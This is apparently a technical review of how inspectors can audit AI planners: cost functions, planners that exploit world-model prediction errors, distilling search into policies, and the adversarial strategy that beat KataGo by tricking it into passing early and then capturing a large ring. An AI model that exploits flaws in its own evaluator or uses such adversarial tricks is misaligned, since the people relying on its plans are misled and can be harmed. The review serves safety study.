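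The encoder can also change while the guardrail stays fixed. If the world model keeps learning, a number that used to rise when a person was near may come to represent something else. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* argues that people who understand the latent states could check each plan for catastrophic outcomes before the system acts. But one commenter asks how anyone could reliably identify a particular thing in a world model that keeps changing. Assran and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing their encoder, though it then can't learn to represent anything new.

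### Auditing a cost before deployment

An auditor can test a cost function on constructed cases without running the robot. The most informative cases change one thing at a time and have a known right answer, like Singh's pairs of states with and without a wall between them. For a kitchen robot, the auditor could construct a series of states, each with a person's hand slightly closer to the gripper, and check that the cost rises each time.

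The auditor can also keep the scene fixed and vary the action. Assran and colleagues did this for a reaching task by computing the cost of each movement in a grid. The correct movement was 0.1 along one axis, and the cost was lowest at about 0.05. The planner would have moved in the right direction but only about half the correct distance, and it could have covered the rest by replanning.

If the cost is a sum, the auditor can remove a term and see whether the plan changes. In the pan example, going straight past the person costs 9 and the detour costs 7, so the robot takes the detour. Without the 5 for being close to the person, going straight costs 4 and the robot does that, which shows that the term affects the plan. But if another term added 5 for hot objects near people, going straight would cost 14, and removing either term would only lower that to 9. The robot would still take the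 detour, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that neither term had any effect unless they also tried removing both.

A distance to a goal image has no named terms to remove. But V-JEPA 2-AC's cost is a sum over a 16 × 16 grid covering the image, so an auditor could check which squares contribute most. If much of the cost came from squares that show a lamp, that would be a warning. This check would be only a rough guide, because the encoder lets one part of the image affect the numbers for another. Little published work seems to audit planners' costs for safety in any of these ways. Singh's tests come close, but they were meant to improve planning.

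An audit of the cost under one set of weights doesn't cover other weights that a configurator might choose later. Rare errors are even harder to catch. Suppose a cost gives an absurdly low score to one state in 10,000. A planner will choose such a state if it comes across one. An auditor who tests 1,000 random states has about a 10% chance of finding one, while a planner that scores 8,000 random candidates for each action has a 55% chance on its first action and more than 99.9% over ten actions. These figures are only illustrative, because real candidates aren't random.

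Auditors can narrow this gap by using the planner's search to look for states with suspiciously low costs. They then need a decoder or a probe to work out what those states are. Some may be real situations that the cost function scores wrongly, while others may be states that no action could bring about and that the world model predicted by mistake.

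## The world model: when the planner exploits prediction errors

Even if an auditor corrected every wrong score in a cost function, the planner could still choose a bad plan because of errors in the world model's predictions. The planner keeps the plans with the lowest predicted cost, and some plans have a low predicted cost only because the model underestimates their actual cost. The chosen plan is therefore more likely than other plans to be affected by such errors, which makes them more damaging than if they affected all plans equally.

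### Why the cheapest plan tends to disappoint

Suppose every candidate plan has a true cost of 10, and the world model's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost out of 10, that prediction will be about 8.5 on average. With 100 candidates it will be about 7.5, and with 1,000 about 6.8. The true cost is still 10 each time. The model's errors average zero across all plans, but the planner picks the plan whose cost the model underestimates most. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

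The error does no harm in this example, since all the plans are equally good. But suppose one plan reaches the goal with a cost of 2, which the model predicts correctly. Another ends at a wall with a cost of 12, but the model predicts 1. The planner will choose the second plan if the search finds it, and a longer search is more likely to find it. The cross-entropy method can make this worse, because it samples each new round of candidates near the plans with the lowest predicted costs in the previous round.

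More computing power doesn't stop the planner from exploiting prediction errors. The planner minimizes `C(M(s, a))`, and when the learned model `M` has errors, an action that gives a lower value can lead to a worse outcome in practice.

### Success falls while the predicted cost improves

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens. Earlier work had described the cross-entropy method as comparatively robust to errors in latent world models. Most benchmarks let the planner replan during the task and score only its final success, which can hide a bad plan. Tian and colleagues instead ran a single search for each problem and carried out the current plan in a simulator after every round of the search.

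The main example is DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the output of a frozen image encoder, on a task called Wall, where an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. The planner uses the cross-entropy method and searches for 30 rounds. On 148 problems, its success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. With 60 rounds, the success rate was 28%. The planner had a working plan for 122 of the problems at some point, but by round 30 it had replaced 64 of those plans with ones that failed.

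The researchers found the same pattern, though much weaker, with LeWorldModel, the small system from Singh's experiments. They tested it on moving a cube with a robot arm and on another two-room task.

| Task | Success at the best round | Success after 30 rounds | Share of solved problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall (DINO-WM) | 56% | 39% | 52% |
| Cube (LeWorldModel) | 68% | 64% | 16% |
| TwoRoom (LeWorldModel) | 80% | 77% | 7% |

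To see why the plans on Wall got worse, they carried out 50 candidate plans from a single round and compared the predicted costs with the true ones. In round 10, when one plan's predicted cost was 10 units lower than another's, its true cost was 8.5 units lower on average. By round 20, the true difference was only 4.4 units, so the planner was choosing plans mostly based on the model's errors.

In all, they tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point. Those seven included all three world models and both planners. The second planner was MPPI, which also samples candidates and favors the ones that score better. The other six combinations lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none.

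### What the log would show

An inspector reading the log of a failed search on Wall would see nothing alarming. In all 61 cases on Wall and all 21 on Cube where Tian and colleagues could compare the failing plan with an earlier working one, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

They also tested whether any number available before execution could distinguish working plans from failing ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen working one. A perfect warning scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, barely better than chance. Several methods for detecting unfamiliar predicted states did little better, scoring at most 0.63. The scores for detecting unusually large actions were at most 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube.

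Decoding the predicted states into pictures would probably not help either. On Wall, the predicted end states of all but one of the failing plans were as close to the training data as real images are. The search had selected for predictions that look like the agent reaching the goal, so the decoder would presumably produce an ordinary picture of the agent at the goal.

This also limits the contrastive explanations described earlier. If a user asks why the planner dropped the plan from round 11, the explanation will be that the later plan has a lower predicted cost. This is faithful, since it is why the planner chose the later plan, but it doesn't help the user predict what will happen. In the hallway example, a user could spot the error because they knew the door was open. Here the prediction looks right, and the user discovers the error only when the agent ends up on the other side of the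 wall.

Carrying out the plans does reveal the problem. Tian and colleagues propose running the planner on about 50 problems, carrying out the plan after every round, and counting how many problems it solved in an earlier round but fails by the end. This requires a simulator or a setting where failures do little harm. It also measures the planner as a whole, so an inspector can't use it to tell whether the plan the robot is about to carry out is bad.

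### A labeling error, and the effect of replanning

A mistake in the data made the losses on Wall so large. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the position labels record only one. DINO-WM learned both, so it predicted only half the change in position that an action would cause, and the search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. Retraining the model on corrected labels raised success to between 82% and 85% and reduced the share of solved problems lost to between 3% and 5%.

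The 39% is therefore weak evidence of how well world models work when their data are correct. The model's error on held-out data, the standard check of its accuracy, looked normal even though the mistake made the planner fail on half of the problems it would otherwise have solved. For an inspector, this is more worrying than the 39% itself. Bad labels also don't explain everything. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside the range of the training data, and forcing them back into range left the loss at 16%. Those plans combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

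Replanning hides much of the damage. In the usual procedure for Wall, the planner stops each search after 10 rounds, before its plans get worse, and can plan again from wherever the agent has ended up. With two plans, it solves 88% of the problems. This works because an agent that ends up in the wrong place can try again. A robot that has carried a hot pan into someone can't undo the burn by replanning. Even where mistakes are reversible, replanning may not be enough. On Cube, the planner still succeeded only 70% of the time with it.

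### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues' repair uses the fact that a plan contains both actions and predicted states, which ought to match. They trained a small network on recorded data to estimate, from two consecutive encoded images, what the agent did in between. During planning, they apply this network to consecutive predicted states and penalize plans whose actions differ from its estimates:

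`cost = predicted cost + λ · (1/H) Σ ‖g(z_t, z_{t+1}) − s(a_t)‖²`

Here `z_t` and `z_{t+1}` are consecutive predicted states, `a_t` is the block of five actions between them, and `s` adds up the actions in a block. `g` is the network's estimate of that sum, `H` is the number of blocks, and `λ` sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the actions in a block add up to 12, but the network estimates a sum of 5 from the predicted states. The squared mismatch for that block is 49.

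The network estimates the sum because the states don't reveal the separate actions. Five movements of 1 can end in the same place as one movement of 5 followed by four pauses. On TwoRoom, a network recovered the sum almost perfectly, but its estimates of the individual actions were no better than always guessing the average.

With this "round-trip check", success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube. It added at most 3.1% to the planning time. On Wall, it also did better than several simpler remedies:

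| Method on Wall, without replanning | Success |
|---|---|
| Standard search, 30 rounds | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop at the best round | 56% |
| Penalize disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Retrain on corrected labels, no check | 82–85% |

The check isn't a general safeguard. It didn't significantly help the planners that had lost few problems to begin with, and for one of them success fell from 67% to 52%. It also assumes that the actions in a block add up, which is less true of a jointed arm, where success rose only from 37% to 41%. And once the search also minimizes the mismatch, it can find plans that have a low mismatch and still fail. This may be why success on Wall with the check was 76% with 30 rounds but 65% with 60.

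Tian and colleagues use the mismatch to steer the search, not to identify individual failing plans. An inspector could log it next to the predicted cost and look more closely at plans where it is large. But a small mismatch would not prove that a plan will work, particularly if the planner has been minimizing it.

### Retraining the model on its own mistakes

Engineers could also try to correct the world model by training it on the kinds of plans it gets wrong. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, using a planner that improves a single plan by following the gradient of the predicted cost. They ran the planner's plans in a simulator to see where they really led, then trained the world model on the results.

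The other method doesn't need a simulator. It makes small changes to the recorded states and actions, chosen to increase the model's prediction error the most, and trains the model to predict the original outcome from the changed inputs. The table shows success rates with replanning. The first three rows are for the gradient planner, and the last is for the cross-entropy method with the original model.

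| World model and planner | Push-T | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, gradient planner | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| Retrained on the planner's own plans | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| Retrained on worst-case changes | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| Original model, cross-entropy method | 92% | 92% | 82% |

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, reported that both methods could close the gap between the model's accuracy in training and in planning. The current version withdraws this claim for retraining on the planner's own plans. That retraining did not bring the model closer to the simulator, and the researchers now call it ineffective. They conclude that a lack of data isn't necessarily the cause of the gap, and that more data and computing power alone won't make gradient planning work. They think training on worst-case changes helps because it makes a plan's predicted score vary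 more smoothly with the actions, so the planner is less likely to get stuck in a bad plan that looks good.

The result makes it seem less likely that engineers can deal with exploited errors by finding and correcting them one batch at a time. But it covers only a few simulated tasks and one kind of search, and the corrected labels on Wall show that better data can make a very large difference when someone knows what is wrong with the old data.

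### A second description of the goal

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) keeps the world model unchanged but changes the criteria the planner uses to judge plans. The paper illustrates the problem with Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The cross-entropy method found a plan with a predicted cost of 4.40, lower than the 4.75 for an expert's recorded actions, but the plan's largest action was 2.32 times as large as the expert's.

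Besides measuring the distance between latent states, the LEAP planner decodes the last two predicted states into physical quantities, such as positions, and checks that these also match the goal. Across four tasks, LEAP succeeded 94.8% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the cross-entropy method with the same world model.

Most of the gain came from LEAP's other changes, though. It uses a different search procedure and starts from a plan suggested by a network trained on expert actions. In a set of 50 trials per task, these changes alone raised success from 77.0% for the cross-entropy method to 91.0%, and adding the decoded quantities raised it to 96.5%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new search from that of the starting plan. If the starting plan produced much of the gain, part of LEAP's success comes from a trained policy, and the inspector has another learned component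 to examine.

The decoded quantities make the plan easier to read, because a predicted position means more to a person than a latent distance. But the decoder uses the same predicted states as the original cost. If the world model wrongly predicts that the block will reach its target, the decoder can report the target position and both tests will pass. The round-trip check at least compares the prediction with the actions. LEAP also needs the goal as a set of numbers, so a photograph is not enough.

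### A different color of canvas

The errors described so far arose because the search moved away from familiar actions, but a world model can also fail because the surroundings have changed. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) built simulated environments in which researchers can vary colors, sizes, shapes and physical properties one at a time, then tested three world models on Push-T.

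| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Color of the canvas | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Color of the agent | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Size of the agent | 22.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| Shape of the block | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

The color of the canvas has no effect on how the block moves, yet changing it reduced LeWorldModel's success from about half to 6%. The starting rates are much lower than in the paper's main comparison, where LeWorldModel reached 94% on Push-T and DINO-WM 92%, so the test conditions evidently differed. The drops within the table are still large for changes that would seem trivial to a person. A kitchen robot with the same weakness could have trouble with a new countertop, even if its cost function, goal and search procedure were unchanged since the inspector approved them.

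Maes and colleagues also compared prediction errors for successful and failed plans, using 256 trajectories at each of four levels of unfamiliarity. The errors grew as the situations became less familiar, but at every level the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. The world model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the planner will succeed. A small error about the position of the door can do more harm than a large error about the shade of the background, because it can send the agent into the wall.

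In the main comparison, a policy trained to imitate the expert scored 75% on Push-T and 84% on Cube, while LeWorldModel scored 94% on Push-T and 72% on Cube. An imitation policy doesn't search when it acts, so it has no way to seek out a world model's errors. But a policy trained inside a world model, as Dreamer's is, can learn to exploit that model's errors.

### What the predicted states have to contain

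Checking a world model's forecast requires knowing what situation it predicts. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, call the latent states of these models "unreadable to humans" and use linear probes to identify the real situation a state represents. A probe's success depends on what information training has required the state to contain.

MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, searches with a learned model that only has to predict the reward, the value (the total reward still to come) and the policy (how likely each move is to be a good one). The model doesn't have to predict the next image or the position of the pieces. If two positions lead to the same predictions, now and after any further moves, the model can represent both with the same numbers, and no probe could then tell them apart.

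A kitchen robot's model trained in this way could leave out a cat that doesn't affect the reward, just as the encoder in the earlier example discarded the color of the pans. An inspector who wanted to know whether a plan would hurt the cat might then find no information about it in the model. The model might have kept that information anyway, but its training gives no reason to expect this.

LeCun's models have to predict the latent state itself, and their training includes some protection against encoders that discard all the information in their input. This makes the state more likely to describe the world in some detail, but it doesn't by itself ensure that people can decode the description.

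### When a latent state must match the world

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that LeJEPA learns a world model under certain conditions. LeJEPA trains an encoder to meet two requirements. Two views of the same scene, such as consecutive video frames, should get similar encodings, and the encodings as a whole should follow a standard normal distribution, which prevents the encoder from giving every image the same encoding.

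Suppose a scene is fully described by some hidden variables `z`, such as positions and angles. The camera turns these into an image in some complicated way, and the encoder turns the image into numbers, `h(z)`. The theorem requires that:

1. The hidden variables are independent of each other and each follows a normal distribution.
2. From one view to the next, they all change according to `z' = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η`, where `ρ` is between 0 and 1 and `η` is fresh random noise. The overall distribution stays the same.
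3. The encoder outputs as many numbers as there are hidden variables.
4. Training fully succeeds, so the encodings have the required distribution and those of paired views are as similar as possible.

Then `h(z) = Qz`, where `Q` is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The encoder has to undo the mapping from the variables to the image, however complicated that mapping is.

The proof depends on how strongly different functions of the hidden variables correlate between paired views. A linear function has a correlation of `ρ`, a purely quadratic one `ρ²`, a cubic one `ρ³`, and so on. Suppose `ρ` is 0.9 and one of the encoder's outputs is 80% linear and 20% quadratic, measured by variance. Its correlation is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, while a purely linear output would reach 0.9. Any nonlinear distortion makes the encodings of paired views less similar, so training favors linear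 outputs.

The researchers also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, a constant distribution and additive noise, the normal distribution is the only one for which this kind of training guarantees a linear result. If training falls slightly short of its optimum, the encoding will still be close to a rotation of the true variables. They checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, though they took some standard results as given.

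A rotation still mixes the variables. If the cup's position is 3 and its height is 1, a rotation by 45 degrees turns these into about 1.41 and 2.83, and neither number alone gives the position. But a linear probe can recover both variables from labeled examples. The theorem guarantees that simple probes can work, but people still have to decide which variables to look for and label the examples.

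### The planning theorem and the robot arm

Klindt and colleagues also show that if the encoding is a rotation of the true variables, and rotating all the variables together doesn't change the cost, then the best plan in the latent space is the best plan in the real variables, with the same cost. The distance between a state and a goal can serve as this cost if both go through the same encoder, because rotation doesn't change distances. Singh's planner was in a much worse position, because its latent distance could fall as the agent moved away from its goal.

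A guardrail that penalizes being within a meter of a person doesn't qualify, because it depends on one particular variable. Engineers would first have to use labeled examples to find the rotation, then apply the guardrail to the recovered distance. The theorem makes that feasible, but the planner's safety would depend on the engineers doing it correctly.

The researchers tested the conditions on Reacher, a simulated arm whose hidden variables are its two joint angles. When they sampled the angles as the theorem requires, the encoder recovered them well, with an R² (the share of variation that a linear formula accounts for) of 0.95. They then trained the encoder on recordings of a trained policy moving the arm towards targets. These recordings break several of the conditions, because the angles aren't normally distributed, the two angles change at different rates, and the joints have limits.

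With those recordings, the true angles accounted for at most half of the variation in the encoding. An inspector would do the reverse and predict the angles from the encoding, which worked better in some cases. With frames eight steps apart, R² was 0.80 for the first joint and 0.78 for the second. With consecutive frames, it was 0.71 for the first and about zero for the second, so an inspector using a linear probe would have learned nothing about the second joint. Straight-line plans in this latent space also led the arm along longer routes than plans made with the other encoder.

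A robot doing useful work produces data much more like the second kind. Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk. This is easy for a simulated arm but would be slow, and sometimes dangerous, for a robot in a kitchen.

The planning theorem also assumes that the planner knows how actions change the state. Klindt and colleagues point out that a system still has to learn this, and the search on Wall found its errors in these learned predictions. LeWorldModel applies LeJEPA's approach to a model that takes actions as input. On Reacher, Tian and colleagues found that the cross-entropy method with LeWorldModel lost 47% of the problems it had solved. Better encodings would make it easier to read where the model predicts the arm will go, but an inspector would still need another way to check that prediction.

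## Systems that train a policy on the results of search

The rules of chess and Go determine the exact position after any move, so a program's search has no prediction errors to exploit. But a program can't search to the end of most games, so the strongest ones combine search with a trained network that suggests moves or estimates who is winning. Several of them train that network on the results of their own searches.

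Such a hybrid is a planner as long as it searches. If the network is good enough, engineers can remove the search and use the network alone, which is much faster. An inspector then has to examine a trained policy that learned from a readable search process but no longer runs it.

### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, is the best-known example. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop with these steps:

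1. Propose. The network takes a position and outputs a probability `p` for each move, along with a value `v`, its estimate of the final result.
2. Search. The program simulates 800 lines of play from the position. It favors moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good values so far, and that it has rarely visited.
3. Improve. Each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, `π`.
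4. Play. The program picks a move according to `π` and continues in the same way for both sides until the game ends. The result `z` is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. Train. The program adjusts the network's parameters, `θ`, to reduce the loss `l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²`.

The first term of the loss pulls the value towards the real result, the second pulls the network's probabilities towards those from the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The updated network then guides the next searches.

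Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. The search finds that A loses a knight to the opponent's reply, so it makes 160 visits to A, 600 to B and 40 to C. Each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability: 20% for A, 75% for B and 5% for C. The second term of the loss is 1.12 with the old probabilities and would fall to its minimum, 0.69, if the network's probabilities matched the new ones. Training therefore raises the probability that the network gives to B in this position and to similar moves in similar positions.

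AlphaZero normally keeps searching when it plays because search makes it stronger. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, with and without search. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 for the network alone. Even a 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time.

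### What the network keeps

After training, the network in the example may give B 75% and A 20%, but it doesn't output the reply that wins the knight. The 20% would look the same if A were slightly worse in every line of play. How much of the search record survives depends on what engineers train the network to predict:

| Training target | What the network learns to output | What it leaves out |
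|---|---|---|
| The chosen move | The answer | How the alternatives compared |
| Shares of visits | How much the search favored each move | The values and the replies behind them |
| A score for every move | How good each alternative is | Why it is good or bad |
| The best line of play | The expected replies and positions | The other lines |

The choice of target also affects how well the network plays. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) described expert iteration, a loop like AlphaZero's in which a slow search trains a fast network. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. One network learned only the search's chosen moves, and another learned the share of the search's visits that each move received. Both failed to pick the search's move about 47% of the time, but the second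 was about 50 Elo points stronger. Its training penalized a wrong choice less when the search had found two moves about equally good, which put more weight on the decisions that mattered.

Anthony and colleagues then trained the second network on 300,000 more positions, chosen from the apprentice's games. This network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. Dropping a search therefore doesn't always make a system play worse, but the inspector still loses the record of the search. The researchers also put an apprentice network back into the search, and the combination beat the original search in 97% of games.

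LeCun plans to do something similar with his Mode-2, the planning mode that scores predicted outcomes. A slide in LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, calls this "Compiling Mode-2 into Mode-1". The planner finds a sequence of actions, and training then brings the policy's outputs closer to those actions:

`minimize Σ D(A(s[t]), a[t])`

Here `A` is the policy, `a[t]` is the planned action at step `t`, and `D` measures how much they differ. The cost function determined the planned actions, but it doesn't appear in this formula.

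Suppose the robot with the hot pan learned its route when the penalty for being close to a person was only 2. That was too low to make the planner take the detour, so the policy learned to go straight. If engineers then raise the penalty to 20, the planner switches to the detour at once, but the policy keeps going straight until someone retrains it. An inspector who read the updated cost function would wrongly expect the robot to keep its distance.

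LeCun also suggests using the policy's output as a first draft for the planner to improve. This design is easier to correct because the planner scores the draft with the current cost function before the robot acts.

### Strong chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a strong chess engine's ability a network can learn. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, and would have taken about 8,864 days if the searches had run one at a time.

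They then trained transformers to predict these estimates. The largest, with 270 million parameters, estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest chance. It reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in blitz (fast) games against humans, which is grandmaster level. It could have memorized few of the positions it faced, since nearly every new game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data.

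Against other programs, its rating on Lichess was only 2299, while Stockfish with the 50-millisecond limit reached 2713. The researchers suggest that the human and computer ratings may not be comparable, that humans resign lost games which programs play on, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also ran a tournament between programs and a test on 10,000 puzzles:

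| Program | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy output only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value output only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
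| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The comparison is rough because the programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive. But AlphaZero and Leela both played much better with search, and the largest transformer was 412 points behind the engine it learned from. Going from 136 to 270 million parameters added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether an even larger network would close the gap.

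An inspector can read more from this transformer than from a policy that outputs only a move, because it scores every alternative. It doesn't output the opponent's reply that makes a move bad, though. (Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead inside Leela's network, but they had to edit its activations to show it.)

The scores also omit how far away a forced checkmate is. Stockfish reports the number of moves to mate, but the researchers recorded all such positions as a 100% chance of winning. In one game, a smaller version of the transformer could have forced mate in three moves but played a line that took five. The network keeps no record of its earlier plan, so it may switch between winning plans and fail to complete any of them. To prevent this, the researchers had the program use Stockfish when its five best moves all scored above 99%, so some of the moves in its rated games presumably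 came from search.

### Training a network to predict the next positions

A network can also learn to output a forecast together with its move. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, trained a small chess network on Stockfish's preferred lines. It predicts its own move, the next three moves by both sides, and the positions in between, without running a tree search. All of these start blank, and the network fills them in over 20 steps, revising the predictions to which it assigns the lowest probability.

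After training on 100,000 games, the network had a tournament rating of 1995. A network of the same type that predicted only the next move reached 1467, and adding a tree search with 100 simulations to the ordinary networks gave 1469. These results don't show that forecasting beats search in general, because the tree search relied on a weak value network, rated 1078, and Stockfish, which also uses search, reached 2689 in the same tournament.

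Predicting positions seems to help a great deal. In experiments with 10,000 games, the network matched Stockfish's move 41% of the time when it learned to predict both future moves and positions, 15% when it predicted only future moves, and 22% when it predicted only the next move.

An inspector can check such a forecast against the rules of chess and see which reply the network predicts. But the forecast shows only one line of play, and the experiments don't test whether changing it would change the move.

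Engineers can preserve some of the alternatives that a search considered by putting them into words. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on descriptions of searches by game-playing programs. Each description gives the chosen move, up to one alternative and, where available, an opponent's reply. A program replays the moves under the game's rules and discards records that it can't reproduce. The training raised one model's win rate from 15% to 45% in a game it hadn't trained on, and its average score on six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6.

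The trained model receives only the board and the list of legal moves, with no search results. If it writes that it rejected a move because of a certain reply, a person can replay the line to check whether that reply makes the move bad, but this wouldn't show whether the reply was the model's reason for rejecting the move.

### How a simple trick beat KataGo

KataGo is a superhuman Go program that works much like AlphaZero, and it has a serious flaw even when it searches during play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. It learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training.

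An early adversary won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing until its moves could no longer affect the result, and this adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another adversary against the corrected program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring.

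This adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won every game when KataGo played without search and 97.3% of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer.

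The error is in the network's evaluation, which serves as the critic. The world model can't be at fault, because KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go, and the goal of winning is also correct. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. An inspector reading the search log would find many alternatives and high chances of winning, but no sign that the ring was in danger.

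More search helps somewhat, but it can't be relied on to correct an error that affects most of the positions it evaluates. Silver and colleagues argued that AlphaZero's search reduces the network's errors by averaging its estimates over many positions. Suppose each estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 estimates will be off by only about 1 point. But if all 100 positions contain the same endangered ring and the network overestimates each by 50 points, the average will also be 50 points too high. To correct this error, the search has to reach positions where the capture is obvious, and it is unlikely to explore them if the network evaluates the ring as safe.

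### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the adversary was carrying out the trick. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different version of the trick to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

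Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. One of these defenses alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The final version of KataGo usually beat the earlier adversaries, but it did not usually beat the last one or a new one that the researchers trained separately with less than 5% of the computation used for that version of KataGo.

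| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | None | 100% |
| 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defense | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 2022, no defense | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on the trick | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, trained on the trick | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
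| After nine rounds, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |

Different versions faced different adversaries, so the higher rates in later rows don't mean that KataGo got worse. Within each version, more search made the adversary less successful. The defenses also made attacks harder at high visit counts, but none removed the weakness.

The remaining defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer. The ring trick also worked on the transformer, so the type of network probably isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which the program only faces an opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses. If neither side has learned to capture a ring, training games rarely end that way, and their results don't correct the network's estimates. A search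 that relies on those estimates can't correct them either.

### Separating the world model from the inference network

In AlphaZero, the rules of the game are separate from the network that learns to play well under them. Yoshua Bengio and Edward Hu proposed a similar separation for general knowledge in a 2023 blog post, *Scaling in the Service of Reasoning & Model-Based ML*. An explicit world model would hold what the system knows, and a separate inference network would learn to work out quickly what follows from it. A language model uses the same parameters for both, which makes it hard to tell whether a wrong answer comes from wrong knowledge or from a failure to apply it.

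Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use this separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals in the world. Its world model produces theories that could explain the data, and its inference network answers questions by taking all of them into account. In simplified form, the correct answer is a weighted average:

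`P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)`

Suppose the robot needs to know the risk that a person will get burned if it carries the pan past them. One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that the person will stand still, which makes the risk 1%. The other, with a probability of 10%, is that they will step back, which makes it 40%. The correct answer is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. Realistic questions involve far too many theories to add up, so the inference network has to estimate the result. If its estimate is 2% and the robot rejects plans with a risk above 3%, the robot will carry out a plan that its own world model implies it should reject.

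This kind of shortfall is called the amortization gap. It is the difference in quality between the network's quick answer and the best answer that a fresh computation could find for the same case. For a policy, the gap is

`gap(s) = C(M(s, π(s))) − min_a C(M(s, a))`

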